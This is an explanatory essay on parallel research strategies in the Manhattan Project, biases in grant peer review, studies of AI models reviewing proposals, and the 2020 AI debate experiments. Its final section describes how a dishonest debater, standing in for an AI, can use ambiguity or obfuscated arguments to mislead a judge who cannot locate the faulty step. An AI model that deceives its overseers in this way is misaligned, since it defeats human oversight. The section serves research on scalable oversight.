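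Taking all five methods to production would cost about $500 million. Conant wanted to keep them all because unforeseen delays could easily make one method six months or a year slower than another. He wrote that discarding two or three might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). He also feared that Germany was ahead.

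The experts' favourites kept changing, which supports his caution. In December 1941 they preferred gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, according to Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), but within a year the project had cancelled its centrifuge plant. A committee of engineers appointed in November 1942 ranked diffusion first and judged the electromagnetic method impractical as it stood. That method would need at least 22,000 separation units to make a kilogram a day, and the engineers wanted each unit's output to rise about fivefold before they would reconsider.

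The project's leaders had hoped to narrow the choice to one or two methods by December. Instead the Military Policy Committee (1942), in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, kept three and wrote that having fewer did "not seem safe at this time". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, had already said that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

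| Route | Estimate, December 1942 | Spent by the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (the K-25 plant) | $150 million | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12) | $10 million, for a small plant | $478 million |
| Plutonium from reactors (Hanford) | $100 million | $390 million |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $27 million |
| Thermal diffusion (S-50), added in 1944 | none | $16 million |
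| Centrifuges | cut back to limited research | not listed separately |

The second column comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and includes the cost of running the plants, which the estimates leave out. The electromagnetic estimate was also for a plant that would make only 100 grams a day. Even allowing for these differences, keeping the routes open cost far more than the leaders expected. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4% of the project's total cost of $1.89 billion.

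### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos also pursued more than one bomb design. Its first choice was a gun that fired one piece of fissile material into another, which its scientists expected to work with both uranium and plutonium. A smaller group worked on implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core compress it.

The gun had to bring its two pieces together before stray neutrons set off the chain reaction. If the reaction started early, the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. The first plutonium samples came from a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, in amounts too small to see, and they gave off few enough neutrons for the gun to work. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously, releasing neutrons, at five times the rate of the earlier samples.

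The cause was an impurity, plutonium-240, which forms when ordinary bomb plutonium absorbs another neutron without splitting. Chemists could not remove it because it is the same element. Separating it by weight would have required another plant like the ones for uranium, and plutonium was attractive because it did not need one. By July Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had accepted that the plutonium gun would never work.

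A critic of the project could hardly have found a better target for a weakest-link attack, because the plutonium gun would not work. If the project had relied on it alone, Hanford would have been making material for a bomb that nobody could build. But the gun still suited uranium, and implosion might suit plutonium. Within two weeks Oppenheimer had moved most of the laboratory's effort to implosion. In case the measurements were wrong, he arranged that for the next month the project could return to the plutonium gun without losing more than a month.

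Implosion required the core to collapse evenly from all sides. Nobody had ever achieved this, and some at the laboratory doubted that it was possible. But a group had been studying implosion since 1943, so Oppenheimer had earlier work to build on. Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium for a test, and on 16 July 1945 the implosion bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

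The alternatives were barely enough. In the summer of 1944 the uranium plants were also behind schedule, so the project lacked enough enriched uranium for the bomb design that used it, and it still had no workable design for a plutonium bomb.

### From alternatives to a sequence

The uranium plants recovered partly because their managers stopped treating them as competitors. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing another method, thermal diffusion, for the navy. In this method, lighter molecules drift towards the hot side of a narrow gap between a hot and a cold surface. The project had passed it over at the start, but in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium only slightly, then feeding that uranium to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the navy's experimental plant. The thermal diffusion plant cost about 3% as much as either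 of the big uranium plants, and Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route.

By April 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. The three plants could be run in series because they all produced the same substance, enriched to different degrees.

The three alternatives had become three steps in a chain, but the chain could survive some failures. If either of the first two plants had broken down, the electromagnetic plant could have kept working, more slowly, with uranium that was less enriched. The electromagnetic plant was harder to do without, since every arrangement in use ended there. A critic who multiplied the three plants' chances of working would therefore have underestimated the chance of getting some uranium-235, although the result might have been a fair estimate of the chance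 of getting it on schedule.

### When several routes beat one

In a 1961 paper, the economist Richard Nelson used the bomb project to argue that apparently wasteful duplication can be good policy. Scherer describes Nelson's model, in which an air force that wants a new fighter builds one or more prototypes, keeps the best design and drops the others. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 0.4 chance of revealing a good design. Otherwise the design is poor. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months.

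| Prototypes | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | 0.64 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | 0.784 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | 0.870 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 0.784 | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million and saves $12 million on average. It saves $50 million if the first is poor and the second good, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and otherwise saves nothing. The third saves only $7.2 million on average, but it also brings the expected finish forward by 4.3 months. If each month is worth $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the third is worth building and the fourth is not.

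Scherer added the last row of the table, which Nelson had left out. If the air force builds the second and third prototypes only after the one before has disappointed, it spends about $10 million less than if it builds three at once, but finishes 19 months later. Building three at once is the better of these two plans only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000.

Scherer found that a mixture of simultaneous and successive experiments often works best for long shots. In one of his examples, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year for over two decades. If the funder has to run all the experiments at once, the best number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. The funder does better to run 87 first, and another 87 only if the first batch fails, which raises the chance to 83%. Splitting the work into more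 than two batches adds little.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel work when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The bomb designs fitted this description well. All of Los Alamos cost less than a fifth as much as Hanford, and its work on implosion made Hanford's plutonium usable in a bomb. The plants for making fissile material fitted it badly, because the project's leaders were in too much of a hurry to test small versions and drop the worst ones. They built several plants at full size, which saved time and protected the project if one method failed, but was very expensive.

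### What the routes have in common

Suppose a research programme depends on a step with a 0.4 chance of success. Having three independent ways to achieve that step, each with a 0.4 chance, raises the figure to 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784, which nearly doubles the chance that the whole programme succeeds. It also makes a weakest-link attack less effective. An opponent who proves that one of the three routes cannot work reduces the 0.784 to 0.64, whereas the same proof would defeat a programme with only one route.

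These figures assume that the routes fail for separate reasons. Suppose all three rely on the same untested theory, which has a 0.5 chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 0.8 chance of working, and if it is false, none can work. Each route still has a 0.4 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 0.496, so three-quarters of the gain from trying three routes instead of one is lost. Scherer warns of a similar risk when one organisation picks all the projects, because it may keep favouring the same broad approach.

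Uranium and plutonium were different enough that the impurity in one did no harm to the other, but both routes depended on how much material a bomb would need. When Groves asked the Chicago scientists in October 1942 how accurate their estimate was, he expected an answer of within 25 or 50%. They told him it was within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. By December the estimate for an efficient bomb had risen from between 5 and 10 kilograms to about 25, which meant larger and more expensive plants. Having several methods gave no protection against this increase, because it affected them all.

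The physicists could not be sure that the material would explode either. They put the probability for uranium-235 at 95% or better, and said they could not be more certain until they had enough of it to explode. The project therefore had to build at least one successful plant before it could test this step, on which every uranium plant depended.

At 95%, the shared step was a small worry, but a doubtful one would have ruined the case for parallel plants. If the physicists had said 30%, three independent methods with a 40% chance each would have given a total of about 24%. A fourth would have raised it only to 26%, and no number of methods could have raised it above 30%. An opponent of a programme with several routes should therefore look first for a step that all the routes share.

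### War budgets and the price of delay

Few funders could afford to copy the Manhattan Project. According to Brookings, it had cost about $20 billion in 1996 prices by August 1945. That was less than the United States spent on small arms and about 0.6% of what it spent on the war. Civilian agencies seldom have budgets large enough to make building every option a minor expense. The project also took scientists and scarce materials from other war work, and in June 1942 its leaders proposed starting with the parts that would interfere least with that work.

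The case for building everything at once also depended on how harmful delay would be, which the leaders judged mainly by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead. The leaders had good reason to fear a German bomb then, and that fear justified much of the expense, but Gosling writes that the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning.

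## Grant review: how much reviewers weigh faults against merits

Most research funders ask scientists to score competing proposals and then fund the ones with the best scores, rather than paying for every route at once, as the Manhattan Project did. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research, reviewers score each proposal from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The agency averages the scores and, with few exceptions, funds proposals from best to worst until the money runs out.

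A reviewer should mark a proposal down for a doubtful step. Researchers have measured how much reviewers mark proposals down for faults, but the right amount is much harder to determine.

### A risky first aim

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave 605 experienced reviewers short summaries of invented medical proposals, written as if by a colleague who had read the full application. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and a second, randomly assigned summary in which the investigator, the approach or both looked risky. In the risky approach, the team could not complete the project's other aims if the first turned up serious toxicity or side effects.

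Most reviewers gave the risky summary a worse score than the flawless one. The risks also changed how much weight they put on everything else. Each number in the last three columns below is the factor by which the odds of a worse overall score rise when a reviewer rates the proposal one point worse on that criterion. The factors come from multiplying the odds ratios in Gallo and Schmaling's statistical model.

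| Where the risk lay | Reviewers who scored it worse than the flawless summary | Significance | Innovation | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Investigator | 65% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Approach | 79% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Both | 88% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

A reviewer's opinion of the innovation clearly affected the overall score when the summary had no faults, but had almost no effect when the approach was risky. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that penalties for risk overwhelm the rewards for innovative and significant ideas. Their figures support this for innovation, but significance kept most of its effect on the score unless both the investigator and the approach were risky.

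Reviewers who read about the risky approach also thought less of the investigator, although nothing in the summary counted against that person. This can be reasonable, because a fragile plan is some evidence about its author. But it means an attack on one step may lower a reviewer's estimate of several other steps.

The experiment can't show whether reviewers overreacted, because it never varied the size of the benefit. Every risky summary described the benefit in the same vague terms, as "high potential for translational impact". Nobody knows whether a larger or more specific benefit would have outweighed the same risk. The reviewers also had no full proposal to read, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

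### Seeing somebody else's low score

Panels usually discuss proposals before they settle on a score, so one reviewer's doubts can influence the others. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two real grant competitions that awarded more than $250,000 at a leading research university. In total, 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects, making 761 proposal-evaluator pairs. Evaluators scored a project, saw other people's scores that the researchers had manipulated to be higher or lower, and could then change their own.

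Reviewers lowered their scores by more points after seeing harsher scores than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, put this more strongly, saying the experiment gave no evidence that reviewers raised their scores at all.

The evaluators' written reasons suggest why. Those who had seen lower scores focused more on finding weaknesses. Those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote more about matters other than the project's quality, such as their confidence in their own judgement. People seem to look for faults after seeing a low score, and anyone who looks for faults in a long shot will find some. They don't seem to look for merits in the same way after seeing a high one.

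Suppose four reviewers score a project 7, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, for an average of 6. If the three supporters each lower their score by a point and the critic doesn't change theirs, the average falls to 5.25. If the critic also raised their score by three points, the average would stay at 6.

Deferring to the critic is sometimes right. If one reviewer has found a false step, it doesn't matter that three others missed it. But the others can't tell from a score of 3 whether the critic found a false step, thinks a step is doubtful, or dislikes the whole subject. They would need to know the reason before deciding how much to change their own scores.

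### Novel proposals and feasibility

If reviewers penalise ambitious research mainly because they see a step that may fail, the penalty should largely disappear among proposals that look equally feasible. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) checked this in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*. They recruited 142 medical researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals on an endocrine disease, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each researcher. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

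To measure novelty, they had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 22 million published papers. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points out of 10, which on average moved it down about seven places in the ranking of 150. Only 12 proposals won prizes, so a drop of seven places could easily keep a good one from winning.

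The evaluators also rated each proposal's feasibility. Controlling for those ratings removed only 23% of the novelty penalty, which counts against a purely weakest-link explanation. Reviewers seem to distrust novel proposals for reasons beyond doubting that they will work.

The 23% may be too low, though. A single rating out of 10 is a crude measure of someone's doubts about a chain of steps, and a better one might have explained more. The main question also asked about a proposal's impact on patients, care or science. An evaluator who took this to mean its impact if it succeeded had no reason to consider feasibility.

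Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that evaluators penalise novelty because existing knowledge is a poor guide to new ideas. They looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own research, but those who worked close to a novel proposal's subject penalised its novelty no more than others did. Evaluators were generally harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. In Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’*, Christoph Riedl, one of the four researchers, put that effect at about 30 places out of 150 and called the penalty for high novelty "comparable in size".

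The more novel proposals may simply have been worse. To test this, the researchers controlled for 27 measures of the applicants' publication records, which should partly reflect the quality of their ideas. The penalty barely changed, which is good evidence that it was not just for weak applicants. But nobody carried out all 150 projects to see which evaluations were right.

### When scores disagree

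A funder that averages scores treats a project that all reviewers find fairly good the same as one that divides them. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants which they would rather fund. The researchers ranked four projects at a time, each shown with a real title and thirty invented scores.

The reviewers cared mostly about a project's average score. Raising it by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose the project, from a baseline of 33%. The same increase in the variance of the scores, with the average held constant, made them 1.8 points more likely to choose it, so they slightly preferred projects whose scores varied more. This preference was stronger when the project was close to their own field, which suggests that experts don't reject every risky proposal they understand.

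They also gave low scores no special weight. Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible one helped. This seems to conflict with Lane and colleagues' finding, but the tasks were different. Carson's scientists weighed other people's scores, while Lane's evaluators reconsidered their own and could go back to the proposal to look for faults. The bias may arise mainly when people reconsider their own scores. Carson's scientists also had no real money to award. When Carson and colleagues told a separate group of 250 to cut one project from a portfolio, the group tended to drop projects that reviewers disagreed about more.

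Even a panel that weighs good and bad scores equally can give a critic something close to a veto. Wu (2023) points out in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review* that funders set their cutoffs close to the best possible score, so one very bad review can sink a proposal that the other reviewers liked. Suppose four NIH reviewers each give a proposal a 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). If one of them changes the score to a 1, the average improves to 1.75. If one changes it to a 9 instead, the average worsens to 3.75. The critic can move the average seven times as far as the enthusiast, only because a 2 is seven points from the worst score and one point from the best.

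In a study by Jerrim and Vries (2020), which Carson and colleagues quote, one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were very good.

### The defence of caution

Reviewers may be right to give faults more weight than promised benefits. They can often tell from the proposal alone whether the second aim depends on the first, but they cannot check a claim that the results will transform medicine, and applicants have a strong incentive to make such claims.

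Suppose half of all proposals are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 80% of the poor ones promise important results. Such a promise then raises the chance that a proposal is good only from 50% to 53%. If reviewers find a serious fault in 20% of the good proposals and 60% of the poor ones, finding one lowers the chance from 50% to 25%. A reviewer who weighs both correctly will look very negative. Gallo and Schmaling similarly note that the summaries in their own experiment described exactly how the risk could stop the project but included little about its benefits. They also cite evidence that reviewers are better at telling good proposals from bad ones than great ones from good ones. If so, reviewers who concentrate on faults are using the judgement they are best at.

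The same reasoning may partly justify the penalty for novelty. Boudreau and colleagues cite patent research which found that unusual combinations of technology succeeded less often but produced a disproportionate share of the breakthroughs. A reviewer who marks down every novel proposal may be right about most of them and still cause the funder to miss its most valuable projects. The few very large successes matter more to a funder of long shots than the accuracy of the average score.

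Finding out whether reviewers are too cautious requires knowing how the rejected projects would have turned out. Stephan and Franzoni note that NIH does not make its unfunded proposals available to researchers. Many rejected projects are also never carried out. In surveys that Boudreau's team cites, 33% to 48% of scientists whose first application failed stopped working on that line of research. Congress learned that LIGO's critics were wrong about the later detectors only because it had paid to build them.

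Comparisons between funders offer some indirect evidence. Scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, produced more hits and more flops than comparable scientists supported by NIH. But the institute's grants are longer and it does not demand early results, so the difference may come from how it treats scientists after choosing them.

Some foundations have tried a "golden ticket", which lets each reviewer fund one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. About half of the projects that the Villum Foundation funded this way would have been rejected based on their scores, as would all of those at the Volkswagen Foundation. The projects that would have been rejected could provide the missing evidence because they were funded anyway. But each had an enthusiastic reviewer, so they don't represent everything that panels reject. Villum also changed other parts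 of its procedure at the same time.

### Scoring value and probability separately

Telling reviewers to favour risky work may not be enough. The European Research Council set out to fund high-risk research, but a study that Stephan and Franzoni describe found that applicants with a history of novel work were less likely to win its grants, at least early in their careers.

Stephan and Franzoni want to change what reviewers estimate. At present, a reviewer who gives one overall score can let doubts about feasibility crowd out the value of success. Under their proposal, the reviewer would first estimate how valuable the main outcome would be, and then how probable it is. The reviewer could do the same for a secondary outcome. A formula would then combine the answers, and nobody would give an overall score. With values u₁ and u₂ and probabilities P₁ and P₂, the expected value is:

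Expected value = u₁ × P₁ + u₂ × P₂

The vaccine programme with six steps has a 0.118 chance of producing something worth 50 times its cost, so its expected value is 5.9 times its cost. A safe project with a 0.9 chance of producing something worth 5 times its cost has an expected value of 4.5 times its cost, so the vaccine programme ranks higher, although it will probably fail. If a critic shows that the factory step is only half as likely to succeed as the team thought, the programme's expected value drops to about 2.9 times its cost and the safe project ranks higher. The attack on one step succeeds here because it lowers the programme's overall chance of success enough to change the ranking.

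The formula in Stephan and Franzoni's essay adds a third term, (u₁ + u₂) × P₁ × P₂, for when both outcomes occur. If P₁ and P₂ are each outcome's total chance of occurring, the first two terms already cover that case, so the formula counts it twice. For a project with two equally valuable outcomes, this inflates the score by 50% if each has a 50% chance, but by only 10% if each has a 10% chance. The extra term therefore favours safe projects, the opposite of the reform's aim.

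Even with the right formula, reviewers would have to estimate the inputs, so someone who dislikes a novel idea can give it a low probability of success, and an enthusiast can give it an enormous value. But with separate estimates, a funder could at least see whether two reviewers disagree about the project's value or its chance of success.

No funder had used the method in actual peer review by May 2023. That October, Wu announced a pilot by the Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting website Metaculus, using life-science proposals. The pilot added a check in which the organisers would later compare the reviewers' forecasts with what happened. If a panel keeps giving a 10% chance to projects that succeed 30% of the time, the funder can correct for the panel's pessimism. The check only works for projects that somebody carries out, and for a ten-year programme it comes long after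 the funding decision.

The pilot also used a different scale for impact, on which each extra point doubles the value. Suppose three reviewers rate a project's impact at 4 and one rates it at 9. The plain average is 5.25, but averaging the values that the scores represent gives the equivalent of about 7.1, because a 9 represents 32 times as much value as a 4. An enthusiast therefore has the kind of power that a critic has on the NIH scale. The doubling scale suits research in which a few projects produce most of the benefit, but it also rewards exaggeration.

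Carson's team reported in 2023 that Franzoni and Stephan were running an experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Such an experiment can show whether a new rule selects different projects, but finding out whether they are better takes longer because the projects have to finish first.

### AI reviewers

NIH forbids its reviewers to use generative AI to write their critiques, but some funders have begun to try it. Spain's La Caixa Foundation used a specially trained language model to screen out about one in six applications to one of its biomedical calls, according to Science|Business. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that two human experts briefly review the proposals that the AI scores lowest, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also judge it weak.

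This is a good safeguard against weakest-link attacks, because one sympathetic reader is enough to send a proposal on to full review. It works best if the three judgements are independent. If the experts know that a proposal has reached them because of a low score, they may look for faults, as Lane's evaluators did.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, compared human and AI reviewers on the same proposals. For each of eight research ideas, a specialist and three AI models each wrote a one-page plan. Four scientists and two newer AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, then scored the 32 anonymous plans from 1 to 5. The scientists gave both human-written and AI-written plans an average of about 3.5. The AI reviewers also gave the human-written plans about 3.5, but gave the AI-written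 ones about 4.4.

The AI reviewers' preference was strongest on clarity and resource planning, where the gap was more than a point. On methods and feasibility, the gap was about 0.6 to 0.75 points. A clear plan can still depend on a step that will fail, and a reviewer who is easily impressed by clarity may overlook that step. But every plan for a given project started from the same human idea, and Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to score the ideas for novelty, so their results don't show whether AI reviewers are hard on ambitious research.

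Some evidence from 2026 bears on that question, but it is thin and mostly indirect. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), a paper on how AI models judge ideas for machine-learning research, reports that their reasoning often resembles that of human experts but that their final verdicts drift towards "medium novelty". A model that does this would underrate the novelty of the boldest ideas, but the paper did not test whether it would also refuse to fund them. *Intern-Atlas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI models favoured safe, well-connected concepts and the ideas they rated as more novel went on to have less scientific impact. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) lists in its bibliography a small study of research proposals titled *Generative AI bias against scientific novelty*.

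AI may also be making the proposals themselves more conventional. According to research reported by the Kellogg School of Management, US grant proposals with stronger signs of AI writing differed less from recently funded work. At NIH, these proposals were more likely to win funding and produced more papers, but not more of the most highly cited ones. If AI reviewers also prefer AI-written proposals, unusual ideas could be disadvantaged both when proposals are written and when they are reviewed.

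Finding faults is easier to test than weighing them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) planted known defects in six real grant proposals, making 42 faulty versions, to see whether AI reviewers would detect them. A reviewer can do well on such a test and still be a bad judge of long shots, because the test doesn't measure whether the reviewer can recognise that a proposal with a real fault is still worth funding. To measure that, an experimenter would have to vary the seriousness of the fault separately from how valuable the research would be if it succeeded. None of these studies of AI reviewers did so.

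Google's Co-Scientist comes closer to examining a chain of assumptions properly. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a set of AI agents that propose, criticise and revise scientific hypotheses. In one kind of review, called deep verification, the system splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them. This can locate a fault precisely, but the reviewer must still ask whether the hypothesis needs the assumption that failed. For example, a drug may kill cancer cells even if the proposal is wrong about how it works.

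Co-Scientist also compares hypotheses in a tournament and revises them as it goes, so a fault can lead to a better version of an idea instead of a rejection. Laboratory tests supported several of its proposals, including new uses of existing drugs against a form of leukaemia. Human experts helped choose what to test, so these results show that the system and the experts together could find some good ideas. To learn whether the system discards good long shots, researchers would also have to test the hypotheses it ranked low.

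## The 2020 debate experiments: when nobody could find the faulty step

In experiments that began at OpenAI in 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues tested AI debate with people standing in for the AI systems. Debaters met arguments they were sure were wrong but could not fault at any particular step. A grant reviewer who attacks a proposal, by contrast, can usually say which step looks weak.

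### Physics questions for judges who knew little physics

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought but little calculation. One problem was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

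Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it, and judges lost track of which objections each side had answered.

So the team structured the debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their answers with two to four short claims and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and this continued until the dispute was about something small. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

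Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one claim and only the ice in another, depending on which meaning helped. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy can't tailor its answers to the rest of the debate because it hasn't seen it. Developers could save such a copy of an AI system, but the human debaters had to replay earlier rounds or bring in a teammate who had seen only the beginning.

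Barnes and Christiano describe further repairs in *Debate update* (2020), including a way of scoring stated confidences that Irving and colleagues had suggested for arguments built from weak evidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the true outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano used a logarithmic score instead. Under such a score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses nearly 11.

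They also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to open up next. As Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2021, an honest debater who knows where the error is can do this several times, because exposing the error wins back all the lost points. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds an error. But the rule favours honesty only if the honest debater knows where to look.

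### The theorem and its unlimited debaters

The hope that an honest debater could always find the flaw rested partly on a theorem. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can settle only easy questions. If one AI offers it an answer with supporting evidence, it can settle any question whose answers are easy to check, a class called NP. If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of moves and play perfectly, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

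If H is the judge, q the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' alternating statements, Alice can win when:

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

The judge reads only one sequence of statements out of an enormous tree of possible ones. That is enough if both sides play perfectly, because a debater with a better statement would have made it. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a class thought to be larger still.

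Perfect play can require unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano did not expect debaters to have unlimited computing power either, but they hoped that AI systems would have clever internal shortcuts and could break down only the disputed part for the judge.

Bob's strategy in the prime-counting debate works only because he can count the primes in each half himself. If he couldn't, he would have to guess which half to challenge. With a single error in the range, his chance of guessing correctly thirty times in a row would be about one in a billion.

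Barnes ran into the same difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she applied Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argued that the pressure and therefore the distance must differ. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was faulty.

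Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on the perpetual motion argument, although it is simpler and might seem enough for the honest side to win. A judge who weighs one large argument against another has to understand both, and the researchers wanted a method that would still work when the judge could understand only one small claim.

Later theory solved part of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the basic version requires one side to write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge, and an AI may reach its answer through shortcuts that take far longer to explain than to use.

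Suppose an AI solves a problem in 10,000 steps, and each step takes another 10,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation has 100 million steps. In a two-level debate, the AI would write out its 10,000 steps, the opponent would pick a false one, and the AI would explain only that step, for a total of 20,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this saving can vanish. If the opponent can't tell which step is false, it has to check the explanations of all 10,000, which brings the total back to 100 million.

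### No factor below X, none above X

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding them is extremely hard, but standard tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, reports the result of such a test and gives a proof that the test is reliable.

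The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that the two claims can't both be true, but identifying the false one may require information about the factors that neither side has. Taken literally, the example has a small loophole. One of the two primes must be below the number's square root and the other above it, so whatever X is, a debater can identify at least one false claim. This loophole disappears if both debaters consider only numbers below the square root, where there is exactly one prime factor. Then one claim is true and the other false, and the honest debater has to guess. Narrowing that range to a single number would take about a thousand halvings, so guessing correctly every time is practically impossible.

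This is an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, though both may know the conclusion is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) adds that the dishonest side can sometimes produce such an argument easily, while the honest side has to solve an intractable problem to win.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint in return, claiming that the proof behind the honest side's test contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge examines either argument, one debater will say that a particular claim is true and the other that it is probably true but might not be. Every claim the judge could check in the honest argument is true, and so are almost all of those in the dishonest argument.

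Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could point out that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it has none, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 gives the judge very little information. They were more worried about arguments in which the two sides look alike.

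### Thirty nodes and less than half the tree

They thought they had found such arguments in physics. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could produce one for every question they had been studying, and they published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They drew each argument as a tree in which every node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. The argument fails if they don't, or if one of the dishonest answers is plainly worse than the honest answer to the same question. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the only way to find it seemed to be to check every node.

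A judge who rejected arguments of this kind for being long and conjunctive would have rejected honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano published two honest trees that each had around 30 nodes when less than half expanded. In a third honest tree, about three icebergs, they had written more than 20 nodes and reached the end of only one branch. If the judge had ruled on one of those nodes, the honest debater would probably have lost, and would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument. So a true conclusion can also rest on an argument that fails inspection at one step.

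The largest disagreement at the ends of the honest trees was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater there, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. But a long argument needs that much confidence in each step. For a tree of 60 nodes that must all be right to be 90% reliable, each node must be about 99.8% reliable given the others. If the judge is only 95% sure of each node given the others, they should be less than 5% sure of the conclusion.

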